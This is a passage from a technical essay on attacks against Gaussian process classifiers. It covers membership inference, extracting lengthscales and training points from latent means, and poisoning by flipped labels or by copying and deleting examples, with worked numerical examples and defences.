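An accuracy measured on 50 examples has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so these results can't show small leaks. Hiding the variance is a sensible precaution but doesn't remove the risk, since the latent mean alone was enough on several tasks.

### Why membership inference worked

Grosse, Smith and Backes offer three explanations for the successful attacks. The most familiar is overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller at long lengthscales, except on banknotes, where both accuracies were 100%. This pattern fits the results for digits.

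Their second explanation is that the training and test data came from different distributions. For the house numbers, and for one digit task at a short lengthscale, the distances between training and test examples varied about 100 times as much as those within either set. If so, the attack may be detecting the difference between the distributions rather than membership. A random forest that can tell the two sets apart would appear to succeed even if the GPC had trained on neither. A tester could check this by running the same attack on the outputs of a GPC trained on a third set of examples. Mixing all the data before choosing the training examples would remove the difference.

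For malware, they suspect that sparse features are the cause, meaning that most of a file's features are zero. On average, fewer than 0.001% of features are non-zero in the Android set and about 12% in the PDF set. However, the digit images are almost as sparse as the PDF files, with 14% to 18% of pixels non-zero, and they leaked at the opposite lengthscale.

They then repeated the attack on the malware data with a sparse approximation of the GPC, which stores inducing points in place of the training examples. The attack's accuracy fell close to chance, with two exceptions, both at the short lengthscale. The attack still worked on PDF malware, and it did very slightly better than chance on Android malware when it used the probability and variance together.

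This result is encouraging for defenders, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, which concerns sparse features. The test used a sparse approximation, which no longer stores the training examples and so could reduce leaks whatever the features look like. The test also covered only the two malware sets, so it doesn't show whether inducing points would protect the digits or house numbers.

### Solving for the training data

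Since a GPC computes its outputs from stored examples, an attacker might try to recover the examples from those outputs. The two versions of the paper disagree about this. The earlier version claims that an attacker who knows the lengthscale can recover n training examples by solving a system of linear equations. It says this takes n + 1 queries with a single lengthscale, or nd + 1 with a separate lengthscale for each of d features.

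The published version says that this is impossible. The latent mean is a sum over training examples, so each query gives an equation with one unknown per example, but the attacker needs equations with one unknown per feature. The one exception is a GPC whose only unknown setting is a single lengthscale, which an attacker who has the training data can compute.

Even in that case, one query may not be enough to identify the lengthscale. For the two-point classifier, a latent mean of 0.25 at (0.1, 0) fits lengthscales of both 0.5 and about 1.35. A second query at (1, 0) distinguishes them, because the latent mean there is 2.29 for the shorter lengthscale and 2.00 for the longer one.

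The published argument rules out a linear system, but an attacker can also solve nonlinear equations. Take the two-point classifier with a lengthscale of 1, and suppose the attacker knows only that it uses an RBF kernel. At (4, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0), the latent means are 0.0281, 0.000849 and 0.00000943. The positive example is so much closer than the negative one that it accounts for almost all of each value. The logarithm of its contribution is therefore

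ln μ(x) ≈ constant − (x − c)² / 2ℓ²

where c is the first feature of the training example. From one query to the next, the logarithm falls by 3.5 and then by 4.5. The second fall is larger by 1/ℓ², so ℓ = 1. The first fall equals (9 − 2c)/2ℓ², so c = 1. Three queries have revealed the lengthscale and part of a training example.

This would be far harder with hundreds of examples and features. Queries far from the data expose the outermost examples first, and a service can refuse inputs outside the normal range. It can also round its outputs. If the service in this example returned only class probabilities, they would be about 0.502, 0.50006 and 0.5000007, so rounding to three decimal places would hide two of the three. Despite these practical obstacles, if the lengthscale is known, the exact latent mean at every input in principle determines every training example with a non-zero weight,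 because two different sets of RBF kernels can't add up to the same function.

Grosse, Smith and Backes don't report a separate experiment on model stealing, which combines lengthscale extraction with membership inference. In the earlier version, they argue that a GPC leaks everything at any lengthscale, because an attacker can get the lengthscale from the data and then the data from the lengthscale. The first step does work at short lengthscales when the attacker has the same data. But the second relies on membership inference, which can only confirm examples that the attacker already has.

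### How one wrong label changes the latent mean

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before training. Under the Laplace approximation, each example's weight in the latent mean is tᵢ − πᵢ, the label (1 for class +1, 0 for class −1) minus the fitted probability. Changing a label from +1 to −1 makes that example's weight negative. The other examples' weights also change, and the kernel determines how far the effect reaches.

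Suppose a GPC has one feature and five training examples, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all in class +1. The signal variance is 25 and the link is logistic. The attacker changes the label at 2. The table gives the latent mean before and after the change.

| Input | ℓ = 0.25, correct labels | ℓ = 0.25, one wrong label | ℓ = 2, correct labels | ℓ = 2, one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.29 | −2.29 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
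| 3 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.44 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.86 | 2.17 |

At the short lengthscale, the wrong label determines the predicted class of every input between 1.5 and 2.5 and has practically no effect on the other training points. At the long lengthscale, it doesn't change the decision even at its own position, because the neighbouring examples outweigh it. Their weights rise from 0.03 to 0.27 in response. However, the latent mean falls across the whole range, so the GPC is less confident everywhere and easier to fool with an adversarial example.

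The attacker can outweigh the neighbouring examples by adding a second copy of the wrongly labelled one. With a lengthscale of 2, this lowers the latent mean at input 2 to −0.38 and changes the predicted class there.

These numbers are for fixed kernel settings. Most operators would fit the settings to the poisoned data, so a contradictory label could also change the lengthscale or the signal variance.

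### A direct test on Gaussian process classifiers

Grosse, Smith and Backes tested poisoning on GPCs in the first version of their paper, from June 2018. They picked 30 target inputs per data set and added crafted training examples near each one, using GPCs with short and long lengthscales. One to five added examples were usually enough, and five would be 1% of a training set of 500.

The result is plausible given the formula, because examples placed right next to the target have the largest possible kernel values. It applies to an attacker who has chosen the target in advance and can insert examples with any features and label. It doesn't show how many examples an attacker would need to lower a GPC's overall accuracy. The published version omits the experiment.

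A classifier that assigns a class only inside a small ball around each training example resists adversarial examples by design, but an attacker who poisons a single example can control every decision inside its ball. A GPC with a very short lengthscale behaves in much the same way.

### Poisoning by copying and deleting real examples

In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) studied an attacker who can copy or delete real examples but not invent new ones. The attacker knows the model and the data, and chooses the posterior they want the victim to end up with. A budget limits the total number of copies and deletions.

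Their method gives each example a count, which starts at 1, and changes the counts step by step:

1. Draw samples from the victim's current posterior and from the target posterior.
2. For each example, compute its average log likelihood under both sets of samples.
3. Copy an example if it is more likely under the target, or delete it if it is less likely. Choose the example with the largest estimated benefit.
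4. Repeat until no change helps or the budget runs out.

The calculation needs only samples from the two posteriors, so it works even when neither has a formula.

Carreau and colleagues tested the attack mainly on regression. In a model of Boston house prices with 404 training examples, 30 changes lowered the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, so an analyst who checked only that estimate would miss the attack. An attacker who assumed the wrong prior picked examples similar to those picked with the correct one.

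In a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, the original data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. After 20 copies and deletions, or 0.12% of the data, the estimate was +6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. So few changes could reverse the conclusion because the original evidence was weak, and a well-supported result would take more.

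None of these regression models is a GPC. Carreau and colleagues also attacked a Bayesian logistic regression for spam, which is a GPC with a linear kernel if its prior is Gaussian. But that model has one coefficient per feature, so it doesn't show what happens when each example has mainly local influence.

The attack carries over to a GPC in a simple way. If cᵢ is the number of copies of example i, the latent mean under the Laplace approximation becomes

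μ(x*) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x*, xᵢ)(tᵢ − πᵢ)

Deleting the example at 2 from the correctly labelled set of five lowers the latent mean there from 2.29 to 0.0015 at a lengthscale of 0.25, but only from 3.65 to about 3.4 at a lengthscale of 2. Deletion alone can't change the decision here, because the set has no examples of class −1. At the short lengthscale, however, an operator who rejects uncertain predictions would then reject those for inputs near 2.

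### Finding poisoned examples

Removing duplicates is an obvious defence against copying, but Carreau and colleagues object that real data often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can switch to deletions, which are much harder to notice.

A defender can look for wrong labels using the weights tᵢ − πᵢ, which a GPC already computes. A weight close to 1 or −1 means the neighbouring examples contradict the label. In the set of five at a lengthscale of 2, the wrongly labelled example has a weight of −0.59, and no other weight is larger than 0.27. At a lengthscale of 0.25, every weight has a magnitude of 0.09, including the wrongly labelled example's. The check therefore fails at the short lengthscale, where a single wrong label does the most damage to nearby decisions. It also flags unusual but correctly labelled examples, so someone has to review each flagged example before deleting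 it.
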